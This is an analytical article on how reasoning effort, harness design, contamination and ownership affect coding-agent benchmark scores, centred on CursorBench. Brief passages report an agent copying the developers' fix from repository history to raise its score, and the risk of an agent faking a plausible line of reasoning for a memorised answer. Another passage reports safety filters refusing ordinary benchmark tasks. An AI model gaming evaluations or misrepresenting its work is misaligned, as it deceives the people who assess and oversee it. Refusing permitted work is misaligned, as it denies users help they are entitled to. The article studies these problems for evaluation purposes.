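Some of the benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so the team ran most combinations only once, and even large gaps can arise by chance. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% on TAU-bench Airline, but that benchmark has only 50 tasks, and luck could produce one or two gaps of this size among 36 comparisons.

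A higher reasoning setting also doesn't necessarily make a run longer. In all six pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the higher setting cost less. Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent, for example, scored 54% both times, at about $1,790 without reasoning and $1,600 with it. An agent that thinks more before each action may need fewer actions, and so reread the history fewer times. The agent may also have given up earlier in some of the cheaper runs. The experiment tests the effect of telling an agent to think more, so its results don't show the effect of a longer run.

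A step limit can make an agent score lower at higher reasoning effort. HAL's generalist harness stops after 200 steps, and its web agent on one benchmark stops after 20. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's screen, set a limit of 20 steps, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high. The model had got into repetitive loops, and 91.9% of its failed rounds hit the limit. With a limit of 100 steps, it might have scored much better at high effort, or it might have failed at greater expense.

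Prompts can also favor one setting. According to Kapoor and colleagues' list of earlier tests, when Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 with reasoning on TAU-bench Airline, it added an instruction on how to make better use of that reasoning. All three scores fell in HAL's generalist harness, which adapts only minimally to each benchmark. The leaderboard now also lists o4-mini at high effort in a different harness, where it scored 56% on TAU-bench Airline, compared with 18% in the generalist harness.

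### Newer models usually gain, but not at every level

HAL's results describe models from 2025, and the team has stopped adding new models in order to study reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the last added. Higher effort raised its score on SWE-bench Verified Mini from 68% to 72% but lowered its score on GAIA, a test of web research, from 74.5% to 70.9%.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight newer models on two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, and Cursor's results on its own benchmark, CursorBench, suggest the same. But the gains did not continue up to the highest effort level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level, where it solved five new tasks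 but failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest reasoning level that it had solved at its lowest. These failures could be due to chance rather than the extra reasoning, because each agent ran each task only once per level. When Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

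On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at the highest, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. All of these runs succeeded, so the extra work did not improve the graded results. But turning reasoning off did not reliably shorten runs. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, which is consistent with the lower costs of HAL's reasoning runs.

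Higher effort can also raise a score by leading an agent to look up more answers, which someone who sees only the score could mistake for better reasoning. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains the repository's history, which can include the developers' fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest level. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at the highest level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

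Smaller experiments from 2026 show a similar mix:

- In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), where agents develop games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. High effort used 3.7 times as many reasoning tokens as low, and maximum used 37% more again.
- In *SWE-Test* (2026), agents look for inputs that expose software vulnerabilities. With feedback on their attempts, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 25.0%, 28.3% and 38.3% of trials at low, medium and high effort. Without feedback, the figures were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%.
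- *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Opus 5 at five effort levels on two tasks. The model already had full marks at the default level, so more effort had nothing left to improve.

### Scoring agents for thinking instead of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) had proposed a reason why more reasoning might hurt in *The Danger of Overthinking*, which came out before HAL. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning instead of getting feedback from the environment, for instance by running a test. In the three forms they describe, an agent plans at length and hardly acts, issues a chain of actions without waiting to see whether the first one worked, or stops because it assumes, without checking, that it has fixed the bug or can't fix it.

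Cuadron and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read 3,908 trajectories by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and score each from 0 to 10. They didn't tell Claude whether the repair had passed. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Each additional point on the overthinking score was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among models trained to reason, and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. But the models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and in the two families compared by size, smaller models had higher overthinking scores. Small models would probably write worse repairs regardless of how they divided their time between thinking and acting, so model size may explain part of the correlation.

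A second test avoids this problem by comparing attempts by one model on the same task. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of tasks at low effort, for $400, and 29.1% at high effort, for $1,400. Cuadron and colleagues also ran it twice on each task at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which solved 27.3% of tasks for $800. Choosing among three attempts in the same way solved 30.3% for $1,200.

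Picking one of two attempts at random should solve about as many tasks as a single attempt, so the score does help identify the better attempt. The abstract reports almost 30% better performance and 43% lower cost, but these figures have different baselines. The first is relative to one low-effort run, which costs half as much, and the second is relative to high effort, which solves slightly more tasks.

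### A symptom of being stuck?

The test doesn't show that overthinking caused the worse attempts to fail. An agent that quits without applying its fix gets a 10 under the judge's instructions, and it would fail whatever made it quit. A judge asked only which attempt looked more complete might have chosen just as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The score also doesn't measure how much an agent thinks or how long it runs. A very short run can get the worst possible score, and a long, hopeless one can get a 0, which is the best. The judge's instructions give the example of an agent that applies the same failing fix three times in a row and gets a 0 because it waits for the result each time.

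o1 even showed less "overthinking" at high reasoning effort than at low, and it solved more tasks. Its average overthinking score was 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low. (The text says the low-effort score was 35% higher, but these averages make it 14%.) OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could assess only the model's actions.

Changing how o1 called its tools had a much larger effect. At high reasoning effort, o1 solved 29.1% of tasks when it had to write its tool calls as ordinary text. With the built-in format for tool calls, it solved 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Trouble with the text format could have caused both the overthinking and the failures, so overthinking may be a symptom. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, and they say that their remedies mainly address symptoms. To show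 that overthinking causes failures, researchers would have to interrupt it, for example by making an agent run a test after a long stretch of planning, and see whether more repairs passed.

CLASHarness suggests why comparisons between models mislead about the effect of more reasoning. Across ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates (rank correlation −0.70). Yet raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high improved results for five of the ten, made no clear difference for four and worsened them only for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

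### Changing the harness changes the length for different reasons

Researchers can also alter run length through the harness. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could switch separately. They tested 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, using Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

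Context management shortens or summarizes old material when an agent's history gets too long for the model. Without it, a run ended when the history outgrew the context window. With a 32,000-token window, the median SWE-bench run lasted only 20 to 30 steps, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. Context management extended the median to between 50 and 180 steps and raised success by 35.7 percentage points on average. With a 128,000-token window, which few runs overflowed, it added only 2.7 points. The agents behaved much the same way with and without it, so longer runs helped mainly because they let the agents finish.

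The other two parts were a written plan that the agent kept updating, and the set of available actions. Normally the agent had separate tools for tasks such as reading, searching and editing files. In the alternative version, it had to do this work with shell commands. These changes had very different effects depending on the model:

| Change | Model and benchmark | Length of run | Success rate |
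|---|---|---|---|
| Plan added | Nemotron-3 30B, SWE-bench Verified | median 5 → 40 steps | 13.6% → 25.2% |
| Plan added | Nemotron-3 550B, SWE-bench Verified | median 108 → 74 steps | 67.8% → 65.8% |
| Shell commands only | Nemotron-3 550B, SWE-bench Verified | 32% fewer tool calls | 65.8% → 69.4% |
| Shell commands only | Nemotron-3 30B, Terminal-Bench | average 71 → 15 steps | 13.5% → 3.4% |

Without a plan, the smallest Nemotron ended 68.6% of its SWE-bench runs before editing anything. With one, it kept working long enough to try a repair. The largest Nemotron rarely stopped before editing, and the steps it skipped with a plan were mostly repeated checks after the edit. Its success rate fell slightly, which could be due to chance, and its cost fell by about 30%.

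Restricting the agents to shell commands shortened runs in two ways. The largest Nemotron combined several operations in one command, so it did the same work in fewer calls. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that no longer existed, and on Terminal-Bench this ended 66% of its runs.

Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and many of the differences on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance. The larger SWE-bench effects are less likely to be due to chance, but they may not hold for other kinds of work. For example, when Mistral Medium 3.5 was limited to shell commands, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, and about a third of its runs there ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, its score rose from 37.1% to 43.8%.

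## CursorBench: a private test built from a company's own coding sessions

CursorBench is an internal benchmark. Cursor owns the private tasks, runs the agents and reports the results, so outsiders can't read the tasks or repeat a test as they can with SWE-bench Verified, which is public. The CursorBench leaderboard lists average cost, tokens and steps next to every score, which lets readers compare run length with success. But the scores also depend on the choice of tasks, the harness and the grader, and outsiders can't inspect any of these.

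### From committed code back to the request

Cursor's engineers build their product with Cursor's own agent. When an engineer commits code (saves a change to the project's history), a tool called Cursor Blame can trace that code back to the prompt that led the agent to write it, as Heloir Yan explains in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (2026). Cursor then has both the engineer's prompt and the code the engineer finally accepted. These pairs become the benchmark after some cleaning, according to a comment by Cursor researcher Sasha Rush, summarized in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026).

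For each task, Cursor restores the codebase to its state before the change and gives the agent the prompt. The agent works in the production harness, with the tools a customer would have. In the Composer 2 report, Cursor says it runs the full set of tasks several times and averages the results. The grader is also an agent, and it can accept more than one solution to a task.

This method probably leaves out requests that the engineers gave up on, because a session that ended without a commit has no code to trace. An agent also wrote at least a first version of each reference solution, so the solution may reflect the habits of whichever model the engineer was using. A strict grader could then favor that model.

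CursorBench tasks require larger code changes than tasks in public benchmarks but have shorter prompts. In CursorBench-3, the version Cursor described in March 2026, the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages. The median prompt is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks.

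### A bug that isn't in the source code

In one CursorBench task, a program requests a score and tries again if the request fails, making up to three attempts. An engineer noticed that the program ended with an error message about three failed attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to fix this from a prompt that gives a file and a range of lines and refers to the production logs.

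The loop in that file is correct. It contains `using`, a fairly new keyword that makes a program release a resource automatically at the end of a block of code. Many systems don't support it yet, so a tool called esbuild first rewrites it in older JavaScript. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild had a bug in this step, and the rewritten code stored any error in a variable that kept its value from one attempt to the next. When the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, the variable still held the first error, and the cleanup code raised it again.

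To find the cause, an agent has to compare the source code with the logs and suspect the rewritten program, which isn't mentioned in the prompt. The logs also contain warnings from unrelated services that could mislead the agent. Grosse, by contrast, named both the faulty pattern and its replacement when reporting the Django username bug.

An agent should be able to fix the bug by upgrading esbuild, removing `using` from the loop, or moving the loop's contents into a separate function, where the variable starts empty on each call. A grader that checked for only one of these changes would wrongly reject the others. Each fix might take only a few lines, so nearly all of the work is diagnosis, and the size of the fix is a poor guide to how long an agent will need.

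Some prompts are even vaguer. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of the engineer who maintains Cursor's tests, mentions a task that consists of a crash report and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

### What Cursor gains by keeping the tasks private

Engineers wrote these prompts to get work done, so the tasks are closer to what Cursor's customers ask for than carefully worded GitHub issues are. The tasks also test whether an agent can work out what its user means. But when a prompt leaves a choice open, the grader has to decide which choices are acceptable, and outsiders can't read its criteria. The criteria have needed fixing at least once, since Cursor lists better ones for some editing tasks among the changes in version 3.1.

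Cursor also renews the tasks every two to three months, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability*, and the median task more than doubled in size between the first version and the third. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, still has the same 500 repairs as in 2024. Version 3.0 of CursorBench consisted of edits, restructuring and bug fixes. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 added planning, code review and following instructions, and version 4.0 added long tasks.

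Fresh, harder tasks can separate models that score about the same on an old benchmark. Cursor points out that Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on Verified, close to the 74.9% scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Cursor also reports that CursorBench rankings match its measurements of real use better than public benchmark rankings do. Heloir Yan notes that most owners of public benchmarks can't run this check because they have no product or users. If the agreement holds, it is a strong argument for CursorBench, but the evidence is a chart that Cursor made from its own user data.

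### Cursor's codebase in Grok's training data

In March 2026, Cursor wrote that taking tasks from its own sessions completely avoided contamination. A few months later it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally ended up in the training data. It acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact effect was unclear. It left CursorBench results out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

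Training on a snapshot of the company's code can help a model in two ways. A snapshot newer than a task may contain the finished solution. An older one still shows how the files fit together and how the engineers write code, so the model has less to search for. Either could raise the score and shorten the run, much as models that have memorized the username fix can skip the search for it.

Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the problem. OpenAI could test whether other companies' models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks because it had the tasks, but only Cursor has the CursorBench tasks. Readers therefore have to trust that Cursor checks every model it trains and discloses what it finds.

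Grok 4.5 was also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Training on sessions outside the test prepares a model for the kind of session the test comes from, though it doesn't leak the test itself. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) makes this point about the next model. The Grok 4.6 model card discloses that Cursor ran CursorBench on a model trained on Cursor workflow data, but hardly anyone who repeats the score mentions this.

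### Training and testing in the same harness

Cursor also makes the Composer models. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, by training it on more code and then on coding tasks in the Cursor harness. The training on coding tasks used the same tools that customers have and penalized habits that would annoy them, such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Composer 2 had therefore already been trained extensively in the environment that CursorBench uses.

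Cursor also tracked results on CursorBench tasks during training. This can raise the final score even if the model never trains on the tasks, because developers tend to keep changes that improve the results they track. Cursor doesn't report how many decisions it based on these results.

Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5 far more on CursorBench than on two public benchmarks:

| | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
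|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Gain in points | 25.3 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, score reported by its developer | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |

Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks from 8.6 points to 0.7 when measured against the score that Kimi's developer reports. Much of its training may therefore have taught it how to use Cursor's tools. But it trained on many kinds of work that the public benchmarks hardly cover, so its larger gain on CursorBench could also be a real improvement at that work.

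Models from other companies tend to score lower in Cursor's harness than their developers report. The report lists both Cursor's score and the developer's in nine cases across the two public benchmarks, and Cursor's is lower in eight. Part of the gap on Terminal-Bench comes from OpenAI's safety filters, which refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers also have an incentive to publish results from the harness that suits their model best, so their figures aren't neutral either.

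The next model, Composer 2.5, showed a similar pattern. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it placed third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. The CursorBench ranking is useful to someone choosing a model for Cursor, who will also get the harness, but it is weaker evidence about which model writes the best code elsewhere.

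Cursor does adapt its harness to outside models. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor spends weeks on this when it gets early access to a new model. For example, OpenAI's models edit files using the patch format they were trained on, while Anthropic's models replace one string with another. Cursor may do less of this work for a model it receives late.

### The owner of the test also makes Grok

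*Working at the frontier* calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because its product supports every major model. Anthropic published that profile to promote its model Fable 5, and Cursor was already selling its own model, Composer. Cursor's conflict of interest grew on August 14, 2026, when SpaceX, which makes Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build in December, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

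A week after the purchase, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that Grok 4.6 ranked first on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports that it scored 70.8% on version 3.2, against 70.5% for Fable 5, a lead of only 0.3 points. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may mean nothing.

The owner's interest doesn't seem to have determined the results, though. By September 10, Cursor had published version 4.0, which ranked Grok 4.6 below Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models that Grok 4.6 had just beaten. On version 4.1, the best Grok entry is in 22nd place. The owner's interest could still affect decisions that a leaderboard doesn't show, such as which tasks to drop, how much work to put into each model's harness and when to publish.

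### New versions, new rankings

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, placing second at its launch behind a model with 64.8%, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). On Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0, it scored 27.7% and ranked 73rd of 81 entries, with each combination of model and effort setting listed separately. Every other model with a known score on both generations of the test also scored lower on the newer one. The older figure for Fable 5.1 below comes from Cursor's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and those for Grok, Opus and GPT-5.6 come from a post that Musk quoted.

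| Model and effort setting | Earlier version | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 73.4% (3.2) | 51.8% | −21.6 |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% (3.2) | 46.6% | −23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% (3.2) | 41.7% | −25.5 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% (3.2) | 41.4% | −29.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% (3.1) | 27.7% | −35.5 |

Version 4.0 added long tasks, so lower scores are no surprise, but the scores of the two models from Cursor and its owner fell furthest. Their earlier scores may have been too high because training had prepared them for the older tasks. They may also be weaker at long tasks than the other models, which is plausible for Composer 2.5, a cheap model that cost $0.68 per task on version 4.0, compared with $17.28 for Fable 5.1. Or Cursor may have changed its harness in ways that suited other models better. Outsiders can't separate the first two explanations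 because each entry has a single score, but if version 4.0 still contains some of the older tasks, Cursor could do so by reporting scores for old and new tasks separately.

The change from 4.0 to 4.1 was smaller. Cursor modified the tasks that test instruction following and gave agents more time. Among the 37 entries in both tables, 12 scores rose, 24 fell and one stayed the same. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%, overtaking Opus 5.5 at high effort. Haiku 5.5 at high effort fell from 42.3% to 37.5%.

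Extra time could explain Argon's rise if the old limit had cut off some of its runs. It is unlikely to explain Haiku's fall, because an agent doesn't have to use the extra time. The modified tasks may have been harder for Haiku, or Cursor may have changed the harness or the grader. Google or Anthropic may also have changed how they serve their models, and chance affects every score. The published tables don't show which of these factors changed the scores.

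Six of the eight Grok entries rose between the two versions, compared with six of the other 29. This pattern would also appear if Cursor had improved its harness for Grok, or if Grok had often run out of time on the earlier version. The eight entries come from only two models, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Still, an outside check would be very useful when the owner's models do better after the owner revises the test.

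Scores can shift even within one version of the benchmark. Cursor credits part of Fable 5.2's score to better prompts and a better harness, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, which is cited in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), an independent record of the leaderboard. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 on version 4.0 therefore means comparing two models in different harnesses.

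### Missing models and missing error bars

The newest OpenAI model on versions 4.0 and 4.1 is GPT-5.6, although GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would end its contract with Cursor and supply no future models. It said this was because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The decision very likely explains why GPT-6 Astra is missing, though Cursor doesn't confirm this on its leaderboard. OpenAI and Cursor reached a new agreement on December 2, and Cursor now offers the GPT-6 family, as Constantin reports, so these models may yet be added.

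Of the 81 entries on version 4.0, 44 are absent from version 4.1, including Composer 2.5 and all the DeepSeek models. Cursor gives no reason in its list of changes. It may have dropped older models because testing is expensive, but readers can't compare Composer 2.5's results across the two versions. The model in first place is also only first among those Cursor tested.

Cursor doesn't publish the number of tasks, the number of runs per task or any error bars. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the difference between two scores near 40% would have a standard error of 6.9 points, so Haiku's fall of 4.8 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and luck would be a much less likely explanation. Cursor's repeated runs reduce the noise, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

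No one outside Cursor has been able to repeat the test. The research group Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores, but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so matching scores on different websites may all come from a single measurement.

### FrontierCode: another company's private test

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a private benchmark called FrontierCode from public open-source projects. It has 150 tasks, written by more than 20 of the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. They spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). That is far more preparation than CursorBench tasks had, but CursorBench tasks are probably more typical of ordinary work because they come from it. Models have also probably seen much of the code behind FrontierCode in training, since it is public.

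FrontierCode asks whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points. The checks go beyond the usual hidden tests:

- The grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the old code. They have to fail there, or they don't detect the problem.
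- It limits which files the agent may change and how many lines.
- If the agent chose different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the hidden tests to them.
- A language model judges style and readability against the maintainer's description.

One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it to print every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the solution would pass a test that checks only the output. It fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

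The people who write each task also test its grader. They write a deliberately bad solution and try to get it accepted, then a good but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it. Cognition reports 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but in its announcement it uses this figure for wrongly accepted solutions in one place and for all grading errors in another.

Cognition is also more open about its methods. It publishes the number of tasks and runs each model five times at every effort setting. It keeps the tasks private but lets other model developers use the evaluation. The headline score is each model's result at its best setting, which slightly overstates performance because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance.

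Cognition also has a commercial interest, and it has changed its benchmark too. The reference solutions in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, the largest drop of the six models listed. But Muse Wonder 1.0 and Gemini 4 Argon, which aren't Cognition's, fell by 22.7 and 21.2 points, while Opus 5.5 fell by only 9.1. Even among models tested on another company's benchmark, some evidently cope much worse with larger tasks than others. This makes weakness at long tasks a more credible explanation for Composer 2.5's fall, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

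### Safeguards

A company can guard against contamination by searching its training data for the code and sessions behind its test before it trains a model. It can also report separate scores for tasks newer than the model's training data. Cursor has disclosed the leak it found, removed the snapshot and replaced tasks, but it doesn't report scores by task age.

To measure home advantage, Cursor could withhold a second set of tasks from the team that trains Composer and use it only once, at release. It could also run its own models in another organization's harness. For the public benchmarks, it already prints other developers' reported scores next to its own, so readers can see the gap for Kimi K2.5.

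Because Cursor owns the benchmark, someone outside the company should check its results. Cursor can't publish its tasks without publishing its codebase, but it could let an independent group run a sample of them under a confidentiality agreement. Another approach is for the tester to use code that other companies own. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made from private codebases that the firm licensed from other companies. The firm tested eight combinations of model and harness in 640 runs, but on only ten tasks, so a single unusual task can change a score substantially.

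Changes between CursorBench versions are easier to account for if Cursor keeps some tasks the same in every version and reruns a few older models each time. The 37 repeated entries and the list of changes help, but neither records changes to the harness. It would take Cursor very little work to publish the number of tasks, the number of runs, the error bars and the reason for each missing model.

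Cursor also reads trajectories when a result looks too good. When Fable 5 scored 72.9%, the team suspected cheating and went through its runs on the hardest tasks. They concluded the model had really solved them, according to *Working at the frontier*. Reading trajectories can catch an agent that looks up an answer, but not one that remembers the answer and writes down a plausible line of reasoning.

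The company's strongest safeguard is its experiments with users. Heule and Katz write that Cursor compares versions of the harness by giving them to different users. It measures what share of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed periods, and uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one experiment, a more expensive model for summarizing old context made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

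These experiments can show when a change raises the CursorBench score without helping anyone. But people sometimes keep bad code because they haven't noticed its flaws, and Cursor runs the experiments itself, as it does CursorBench.

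## CursorBench scores when the same model is told to think more

Cursor tests most models on CursorBench at several reasoning-effort settings, using the same private tasks each time, so readers can compare a model's results across settings. Its table for version 4.1 lists the average score, cost, tokens and steps for 53 combinations of 12 models and their settings. Every model scores higher at each higher setting, whereas more reasoning often failed to help in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 experiments.

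### Forty-one rises out of forty-one

The models have between three and six settings each, which makes 41 comparisons between one setting and the next. The score rises in all 41, and so does the number of tokens. This table compares each model's lowest setting with its highest:

| Model | Score at lowest setting | Score at highest setting | Gain in points | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
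| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 23.9% (low) | 61.4% (extra high) | 37.5 | × 19.6 | × 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% (low) | 54.4% (max) | 22.6 | × 24.8 | × 9.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 27.8% (low) | 48.4% (max) | 20.6 | × 14.6 | × 6.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21.3% (minimal) | 41.9% (max) | 20.6 | × 4.4 | × 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% (low) | 65.4% (extra high) | 19.9 | × 7.0 | × 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% (low) | 40.9% (max) | 17.9 | × 7.8 | × 4.5 |
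| Grok 4.7 | 31.5% (low) | 48.6% (extra high) | 17.1 | × 6.2 | × 2.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 42.7% (low) | 58.1% (max) | 15.4 | × 10.9 | × 4.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% (low) | 44.3% (extra high) | 11.2 | × 3.5 | × 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.9% (low) | 56.5% (high) | 8.6 | × 3.3 | × 1.0 |
| Fable 5.2 | 53.4% (low) | 61.3% (max) | 7.9 | × 13.4 | × 8.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.0% (low) | 61.5% (high) | 6.5 | × 2.4 | × 0.8 |

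Some of the 41 rises are small enough to be luck, such as Argon's gain of 0.7 points from medium to high, but luck can't explain the whole pattern. If effort made no difference, a model's scores would be equally likely to come out in any order, and a model with five settings would have scores in rising order only once in 120 times. The chance of all 12 models having scores in rising order would be about 1 in 2 × 10²⁰.

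Earlier versions of the benchmark show nearly the same thing. In Cursor's table for version 4.0, scores rose in 60 of 62 comparisons. In the other two, Opus 5.5 scored the same at high and extra high, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell by 0.7 points from medium to high, where it also used slightly fewer tokens and steps. In the table for version 3.2, scores rose in 37 of 38 comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.5, which scored 58.4% at both high and extra high, although it used 44% more tokens at extra high.

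### Each further point costs more

Fable 5.2 scores 7.9 points higher at max than at low, using 13 times the tokens and almost 9 times the steps. Hydrogen scores 37.5 points higher at extra high than at low, using about 20 times the tokens. One reason Hydrogen gains more is that it does much less work at low, where it writes about 10,000 tokens per task compared with Fable's 40,000 or so.

Hydrogen at its medium setting uses about as many tokens as Fable at its low setting. At extra high, both models use nearly five times as many tokens as at those settings, but Hydrogen gains 15.0 points and Fable gains 5.4. Fable started 7 points higher, so part of the explanation is probably that it had already solved more of the tasks that extra work can solve. Some of the remaining tasks may need knowledge that the model lacks, or have a prompt so vague that the agent works hard on the wrong thing.

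The cost of each improvement shows how quickly returns diminish. If the score is read as the share of tasks solved, the extra money divided by the extra tasks gives a price for each additional success:

| Change of setting | Fable 5.2: gain | Price per additional success | Hydrogen: gain | Price per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 0.8 points | $94 | 22.5 points | $4 |
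| Medium to high | 2.3 points | $239 | 10.9 points | $30 |
| High to extra high | 2.3 points | $319 | 4.1 points | $86 |
| Extra high to max | 2.5 points | $1,211 | – | – |

The prices based on small gains are rough, because one point of noise would change them a lot. But moving Fable up to max adds about $30 to the cost of every task, including those it already solved. Switching models can be a much cheaper way to raise the score. Neon scores 63.7% at its high setting for $6.54 per task, while Fable scores 61.3% at max for $48.11.

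Anthropic recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort in its documentation page *Effort*, and says that most of the capability gain is already present at that setting and that max often adds little. On CursorBench, however, Fable gains 3.1 points between low and high and another 4.8 between high and max, so more than half of the improvement comes after the recommended setting. Going from high to max takes five times the tokens.

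Returns don't diminish smoothly for every model. Muse Spark's largest gain, 7.3 points, comes from the step from extra high to max, which uses only 20% more tokens. The same step gained 4.1 points on version 4.0, so part of the newer gain may be luck.

### Different models at the same setting

All 12 models have a high setting. At that setting, Neon scores 63.7% in 56 steps, while Muse Spark scores 32.1% in 85 steps. Haiku 5.5 scores 37.5% in runs about as long as Neon's, taking 61 steps and 77,000 tokens to Neon's 56 steps and 89,000 tokens. One can therefore tell little about a run from its number of steps without knowing which model produced it.

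The rank correlation puts a number on this. Rank the 12 models by steps and again by score, with tied models sharing the average rank, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. The squares of these differences add up to 189.5, and the usual formula gives

1 − 6 × 189.5 / (12 × (12² − 1)) = 0.34.

Models that take more steps at high tend to score slightly better, but two models, Muse Spark and Neon, account for 145 of the 189.5. Muse Spark took the third-most steps and had the lowest score, while Neon took the fourth-fewest and had the highest. The correlation rises to 0.58 without Muse Spark and to 0.80 without both. Leaving out only GPT-5.6 Sol lowers it to 0.22. There is no good reason to leave out any of these models, but the correlation changes too much when one model is left out to settle whether taking more steps goes with a higher score.

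The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, which covers both a moderate negative correlation and a strong positive one. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 12 models as independent. Four are from Google and four are from Anthropic, and models from the same company probably share training methods and behavior.

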